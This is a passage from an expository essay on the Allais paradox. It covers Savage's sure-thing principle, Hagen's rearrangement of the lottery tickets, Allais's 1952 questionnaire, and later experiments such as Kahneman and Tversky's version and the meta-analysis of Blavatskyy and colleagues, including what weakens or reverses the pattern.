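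Savage could ignore tickets 12 to 100 because of the sure-thing principle. He introduced it with the example of a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing. Savage's formal version is an axiom he labelled P2. Suppose two acts have the same results outside some event. Replacing those shared results with any other shared results must not change the preference between the acts. Replacing $500,000 with nothing on tickets 12 to 100 turns A into C and B into D, so a person who prefers A to B and D to C breaks P2.

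Dietrich and colleagues stress that the businessman's principle differs from P2. The story depends on what the businessman would prefer "knowing that" one candidate will win, and in the main text of the book Savage formally defines this idea only by assuming P2. So the story can't prove P2 within his system. It appeals to common sense, and Savage thought hardly any other principle of decision was so readily accepted.

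### Hagen's rearrangement

Allais's lotteries specify only the probabilities, and it was Savage who decided which tickets win. Ole Hagen objected in 1972 that other arrangements fit the probabilities equally well. His example leaves A, B and C as they were and moves D's ten winning tickets to the end:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
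| B | nothing | $2.5 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing | nothing |
| D | nothing | nothing | nothing | $2.5 million |

C and D now agree only on tickets 12 to 90. If you take those tickets out of both pairs, the choice between A and B no longer looks like the choice between C and D. Allais took up the objection in 1979, and Mongin calls Savage's reasoning specious because of it.

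That verdict is too harsh if the person choosing cares only about probabilities. For such a person, D is the same lottery whichever ten tickets win. Savage can then argue that C is better than D in his own table, that D there is exactly as good as D in Hagen's, and that C is therefore better than D in Hagen's table too. Besides the sure-thing principle, this argument assumes that preferences between uncertain acts are transitive and that they depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty*, the 1987 paper from Bell Labs, calls the second assumption the reduction principle. It is broader than the reduction of compound lotteries because it covers tickets and events as well as two-stage draws.

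Some people might well reject the reduction principle. In regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, people compare what they get with what they would have got from the other option. Someone who takes D in Savage's table will wish she had taken C only if ticket 1 comes up, but in Hagen's table she will wish this if any of eleven tickets comes up. She therefore has a reason to treat the two arrangements differently, and can use Hagen's objection to resist Savage's argument.

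Allais can't use this objection to defend choosing D without giving up part of his own theory, in which the worth of a lottery depends on the probabilities of the various psychological values. Moving the winning tickets leaves those probabilities unchanged. His better reply is to accept Savage's table but refuse to ignore the last column. A is certain because all hundred tickets pay $500,000. If you ignore tickets 12 to 100, you can no longer tell a guaranteed fortune from an 11% chance of one, and that difference was the prudent person's reason for choosing A. Allais and Savage's main disagreement was over whether this is a good reason, which can't be settled with either table.

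### Whether Savage corrected an error

Dietrich and colleagues examine Savage's change of mind as a piece of reasoning. They start from the philosopher John Broome's complaint that many writers list the requirements of rationality and assume people can reason their way to meeting them. Believing you ought to prefer C doesn't make you prefer it, any more than believing you ought to enjoy opera makes you enjoy it.

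Savage's reasoning withstands this complaint because he bases his preference for C on the tickets, not on his axiom. If the ticket drawn is one of the first eleven, he would rather have C than D. If it is any other ticket, he doesn't mind which he has. Since it could be one of the first eleven, he prefers C. Each step seems right to him. This new preference conflicts with his earlier one for D, which fades without further argument.

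Savage's error is harder to identify. When he first preferred D, he understood the prizes and the probabilities, and he wasn't acting against his better judgement. He later came to picture the choice differently. With a list of percentages, he is likely to compare an 89% chance of nothing with a 90% chance, which look almost the same. With the ticket table, he is more likely to notice ticket 1, where the gamble loses and the gift does not.

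Savage's own illustration has the same gap. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the bill to $2,228.41. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it, and realises he has made an error. But $93.85 may seem smaller than it should next to the price of a car, or larger than it should on its own, and Savage doesn't explain why the second judgement is the correct one.

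Savage had a reason to trust the ticket table, since it sets out the acts, states of the world and consequences from which he had built his theory. Other people need not share that reason. Dietrich and colleagues imagine someone who agrees with every step of Savage's argument and notices that she now has both her original preference for D and the opposite one. Her preference for D may not be the one that fades, and even if it does, it may return when she looks at the percentages again. Savage showed how a careful person can come to obey his axiom by honest reasoning, but not that someone who reflects just as carefully and stays with A and D is making a mistake. Psychologists later presented arguments like his to experimental subjects to see how many would change their minds. Savage did not think the matter depended on how many did, since he regarded the sure-thing principle as something like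 a rule of logic and could go on recommending it to people who rejected it.

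## What people chose, from the 1952 questionnaire to recent tests

Allais had told his opponents to observe how rational people choose, and later in 1952 he did so himself. He posted a long questionnaire to selected correspondents, most of them decision theorists, and gave a shorter version to members of a seminar he ran in Paris. The questions appeared the next year in a French statistical journal, in Allais (1953), *La psychologie de l'homme rationnel devant le risque*, but the results did not appear until 1979.

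The questionnaire included the paradox but, as Mongin notes, did not emphasize it. Allais designed most of the questions, including the one about inheritances, to measure how strongly people prefer one sum of money to another.

Savage took part by letter. He and Allais had corresponded since December 1951, when Savage asked for comments on a manuscript. Heukelom found several sketches of Savage's own utility curve for income in Savage's papers. Savage sent Allais a final version, dated 23 December 1952. A long letter from Savage on 10 March 1953 more or less ended the discussion. Allais also sent the questionnaire to Friedman, though Friedman usually answered his letters in a line or two.

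Allais kept 101 sets of answers for analysis. In his 2014 French article, Mongin divides them into 52 from the post and 49 from the seminar. In his 2019 English article, he gives 53 and 49, which add up to 102, so the 53 is probably a slip. Allais reported the answers on his counterexamples in a note of about a dozen lines. On the paradox, 46% of respondents violated expected utility theory, a lower share than on his other counterexamples.

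That figure is a problem for Allais because he had chosen people he thought rational, and more than half of them made choices consistent with expected utility. If the other 46% were just as rational, their choices support only his weaker conclusion, that a rational person may depart from expected utility.

The sample supports only weak conclusions, because Allais had no systematic rule for choosing respondents, the two groups answered slightly different questions, and he published little beyond averages and percentages. In 1954, Ward Edwards, a leading psychologist of decision making, dismissed the questionnaire as unusable. Later experimenters did confirm one of its findings, that the same person's utility curve differed depending on the kind of question used to measure it. Expected utility theory requires a single curve.

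### The 1979 volume

Allais published these results in *Expected Utility Hypotheses and the Allais Paradox* (Allais and Hagen, 1979), a 715-page book that appeared eight years after Savage died. It opens with Hagen's introductory survey, followed by the English translation of the 1952 memoir. The next part contrasts the memoir's theory with expected utility theory, which Allais later called the neo-Bernoullian position. De Finetti's contribution, "A Short Confirmation of My Standpoint", is one page long. Marschak wrote on psychological values, Oskar Morgenstern contributed "Some Reflections on Utility", and Yakov Amihud wrote a critical examination of the new utility theory and a reply to Allais.

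The next part contains newer work, including chapters by Peter Fishburn and by Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot, and a long experimental study by Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson. Allais then answers everyone in a rejoinder of more than 260 pages, over a third of the book.

The book's title helped establish the name "Allais paradox", but Allais distanced himself from that name by calling his 1977 rejoinder *The So-Called Allais Paradox and Rational Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

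### Asking people for their reasons

By then, experimenters had been testing the paradox for more than a decade. The early ones counted choices and also wanted to know whether people would stand by A and D after hearing the arguments, the point on which Allais and Savage had disagreed.

MacCrimmon published the first of these experiments in 1968. He recast Allais's lotteries as investment problems and asked business executives to choose between the options. Each executive then read two answers, supposedly from earlier participants. One defended B and D by appealing to independence, and the other defended A and D by appealing to certainty. The executives said which answer they preferred and why. MacCrimmon repeated the procedure with small changes and then interviewed each executive.

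During MacCrimmon's interviews, the executives moved towards the independence axiom. Some may have taken the interviewer's explanations as a hint about the right answer, so the shift does not clearly support Savage. MacCrimmon also did not report how many of those who moved had reasons that matched their choices. Mongin further objects that MacCrimmon, like Savage with his tickets, specified which events produced each prize, so the experiment did not test a condition on probabilities alone.

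In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried to remove the interviewer's influence. They used Allais's probabilities, with hypothetical prizes of $1 million and $5 million. Their 29 subjects chose, read an argument for the choices they had not made, and chose again. In the final round, 17 chose A and D.

Slovic and Tversky then had new subjects rate the two arguments before making any choices. These subjects tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but their choices mostly agreed with expected utility theory. Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile the two experiments and drew no overall conclusion. People in the first experiment may have been defending choices they had already made. That would explain why they persisted, but not why the second group tended to choose against the argument they rated higher.

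Experimenters in Osnabrück later repeated the first of these tests with 147 people and real payments. At the start, 60 people violated the sure-thing principle, divided about evenly between the Allais pattern and its reverse, B and C. All 60 read Savage's argument, and 32 changed their choices to obey the principle. The other 87 read Allais's argument, and 31 changed to the Allais pattern. By the end, 61 people violated the principle, 50 with the Allais pattern and 11 with its reverse.

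Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got results more favourable to Savage in 2022 by asking subjects about the sure-thing principle before giving them the choices. They found that 83% of subjects wanted their choices to follow the principle, and three-quarters of these then broke it. When shown the conflict, 34% of those who had broken it changed their choices and 16% gave up the principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are mainly mistakes. People who revised anything usually changed their choices, but about half of those shown the conflict left it as it was, and it is hard to say whether they had made a mistake or had never been much attached to the principle.

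### Kahneman and Tversky's version

Tversky gave up this line of research soon after his work with Slovic. In 1979 he and Daniel Kahneman published their paper on prospect theory, a rival account of how people choose under risk. They opened their case against expected utility with a modified Allais paradox. The first choice was between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500.

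The new amounts strengthen both attractions that Savage had described. Someone who gives up the certain 2,400 pounds can gain at most 100 more, so the sure sum looks much better than the gamble. In the second pair, the chances of winning, 33% and 34%, are so close that people can easily choose by the size of the prize. Kahneman and Tversky reported that 82% took the certain sum in the first pair, 83% took the chance of 2,500 in the second, and 61% did both.

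These three percentages can't all be right. There were 72 subjects, so 82% is 59 people and 83% is 60. At least 47 people must then belong to both groups, but 61% is only 44. When Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reconstructed the data for *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022), they got an impossible count of −3 people for the reverse pattern. They suspect a rounding or reporting error. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, since the violation rate is very high however the figures are read.

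Mongin considers 61% less representative than the other rates from the period, which are mostly between 27% and 42%. That range also needs some care, since Jullien (2017) objects in a reply, *À la recherche de la signification perdue du paradoxe d'Allais*, that Mongin mixes data on the common consequence and common ratio effects. The distinction matters because MacCrimmon and Larsson, among others, found clearly more violations with common ratio problems.

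For Mongin, the important change in 1979 was that Kahneman and Tversky gave their subjects no arguments to read and no chance to reconsider. Kahneman and Tversky wanted to know how people choose, and left the question of how people should choose to the supporters of expected utility. Most later experimenters did the same, which made experiments simpler and easier to repeat and produced a large body of evidence against expected utility as a description of behaviour. But a count of first choices can't show whether people would defend those choices, so it has little bearing on the dispute between Allais and Savage.

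### Certainty or the fear of nothing

Kahneman and Tversky attributed the pattern to a certainty effect, in which people give extra weight to certain outcomes compared with merely probable ones. Allais's explanation was similar, but he offered it as a reason for choosing A rather than as a fact about behaviour.

Certainty can't be the whole explanation for the violations. MacCrimmon and Larsson, who systematically varied the prizes and probabilities with 19 subjects, still found violations when they replaced the certain option with a suitable gamble. Morlat had reported the same with his guillotine example.

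A simpler explanation is that people may prefer A mainly because it is the only one of the four lotteries in which they can't end up with nothing, rather than because it is certain. Stecher and two co-authors (2020) call this aversion to receiving nothing the zero effect. Their laboratory experiments found support for it, and weak or no evidence for a certainty effect. The two explanations could be distinguished by making the worst result of B a modest prize, so that A would still be the only certain option but B would no longer carry a risk of receiving nothing.

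### What weakens or reverses the pattern

The Allais pattern depends heavily on the design of the experiment, although by the 1980s most researchers regarded it as a dependable result. Blavatskyy and colleagues re-analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". The figures below come from an earlier version of their paper, which lists 83 experiments from 30 studies, with 9,152 pairs of choices. On a one-sided test at the 5% level, the Allais pattern is significantly more common than its reverse in 38 of the 83 experiments. The reverse is significantly more common in 17, and there is no significant difference in the other 28.

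Three sets of experiments from their list show how large the differences can be. John Conlisk tested Allais's lotteries in 1989 with imaginary prizes of millions of dollars. He described the lotteries to some people as a list of probabilities and to others as a draw in three steps. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller compared large and small prizes, both real and imaginary, in a representative sample of the Dutch population in 2012. Aurélien Baillon and colleagues used small real prizes and different probabilities in 2016. The table gives the top prize in 2010 dollars.

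| Experiment | Top prize | People | Obeyed the theory | Allais pattern | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, list of probabilities | $8.8 million, imaginary | 236 | 50% | 44% | 7% |
| Conlisk, three steps | $8.8 million, imaginary | 212 | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| Huck and Müller, large prizes | $5.7 million, imaginary | 401 | 51% | 34% | 16% |
| Huck and Müller, small prizes | $28, imaginary | 501 | 79% | 15% | 6% |
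| Huck and Müller, small prizes | $28, real | 524 | 74% | 19% | 7% |
| Baillon and colleagues, fourth problem | $23, real | 155 | 41% | 3% | 56% |

Conlisk's results are evidence about which assumption people violate. Describing the lotteries in steps separates the common consequence from the rest, which makes it easier to see that both pairs involve the same decision, and far fewer people then show the Allais pattern. If people rejected only independence, the description should make no difference, because the final probabilities are the same. Many people seem willing to follow independence when they can see the stages, but don't treat a staged lottery as equivalent to a plain list of the same probabilities. This supports the minority of theorists who doubted the reduction of compound lotteries. Across all the experiments, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that presenting the options as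 plain lists raises the chance of the Allais pattern by 13.5 percentage points.

Huck and Müller's experiment helps to separate the effect of prize size from the effect of real payment. Experimenters can't afford to hand out millions, so large prizes are nearly always imaginary, and a simple comparison of real with imaginary prizes also compares small with large. With a top prize of $28, Huck and Müller found about the same number of violations whether or not they paid. When they raised the imaginary prize to millions, the Allais pattern became about twice as common. Among students in their laboratory, it rose from 5% to 29%. MacCrimmon and Larsson had concluded that only the relative size of the prizes matters, but they had only 19 subjects.

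Allais's explanation predicts the effect of size, since a guaranteed $6 is not a fortune. Calling the finding "fragile" is misleading in this respect, because the pattern appears fairly reliably under the conditions Allais described. But nobody should expect it in everyday decisions about small sums.

The reversals are harder for Allais to explain. In his lotteries, the probability taken from the middle prize is split ten to one between the top prize and nothing. In most experiments that found the reverse pattern, the split was about even. In Pavlo Blavatskyy's 2013 experiment, for example, people chose first between a middle prize for certain and a gamble with a 25% chance of the top prize, a 50% chance of the middle one and a 25% chance of nothing, and then between a 50% chance of the middle prize and a 25% chance of the top one. Only 4% showed the Allais pattern, while 44% gave up the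 certain prize in the first choice and then chose the safer gamble in the second.

This suggests that the original result is partly due to the similarity of 10% and 11%. When the probabilities in the second pair are 25% and 50%, people can't easily ignore the difference and choose the bigger prize. But an even split does not always reverse the pattern. Colin Camerer used one in 1989 with an imaginary top prize worth about $44,000, and 57% of his 30 subjects still showed the Allais pattern. With a small imaginary prize, the pattern and its reverse were equally common. Most experiments with an even split have used small prizes, so it is hard to tell how much of the reversal comes from the split and how much from the size of the prizes.

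### Preferences or slips

People who choose B and C violate expected utility theory as much as those who choose A and D, so the reversals do not support the theory as a description of how people choose. A defender of the theory could argue that many violations are mistakes. Suppose everyone prefers A and C, but makes the wrong choice 5% of the time in the first pair and 30% of the time in the second, where the options are harder to tell apart. Then 28.5% will choose A and D (0.95 × 0.30), and only 3.5% will choose B and C (0.05 × 0.70). This looks like a clear Allais paradox, although nobody's preferences violate the theory. If everyone prefers B and D, the same error rates produce the reverse pattern.

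But slips alone can't produce an expected share of 50% or more for either pattern if people slip independently and choose what they prefer more than half the time in each pair. Kahneman and Tversky's 61% is above that limit, as are the 63% that Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren found among 102 people in 2007 and the 56% who showed the reverse pattern in Baillon and colleagues' experiment. At least some people in these experiments probably had preferences that the theory forbids. When the rate is only 20% or 30%, counting choices can't show whether people had such preferences or were careless.

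Experimenters can also ask for valuations instead of choices. They ask how large the top prize would have to be for B to be as good as A, and then for D to be as good as C. Under expected utility theory, both answers should be the same. Someone with Allais's preferences would name more than 500 million in the first case and less in the second. If errors are as likely to push an answer up as down, they should roughly cancel out over many people, while errors in choices may not. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, compare the two methods as tests of the paradox.
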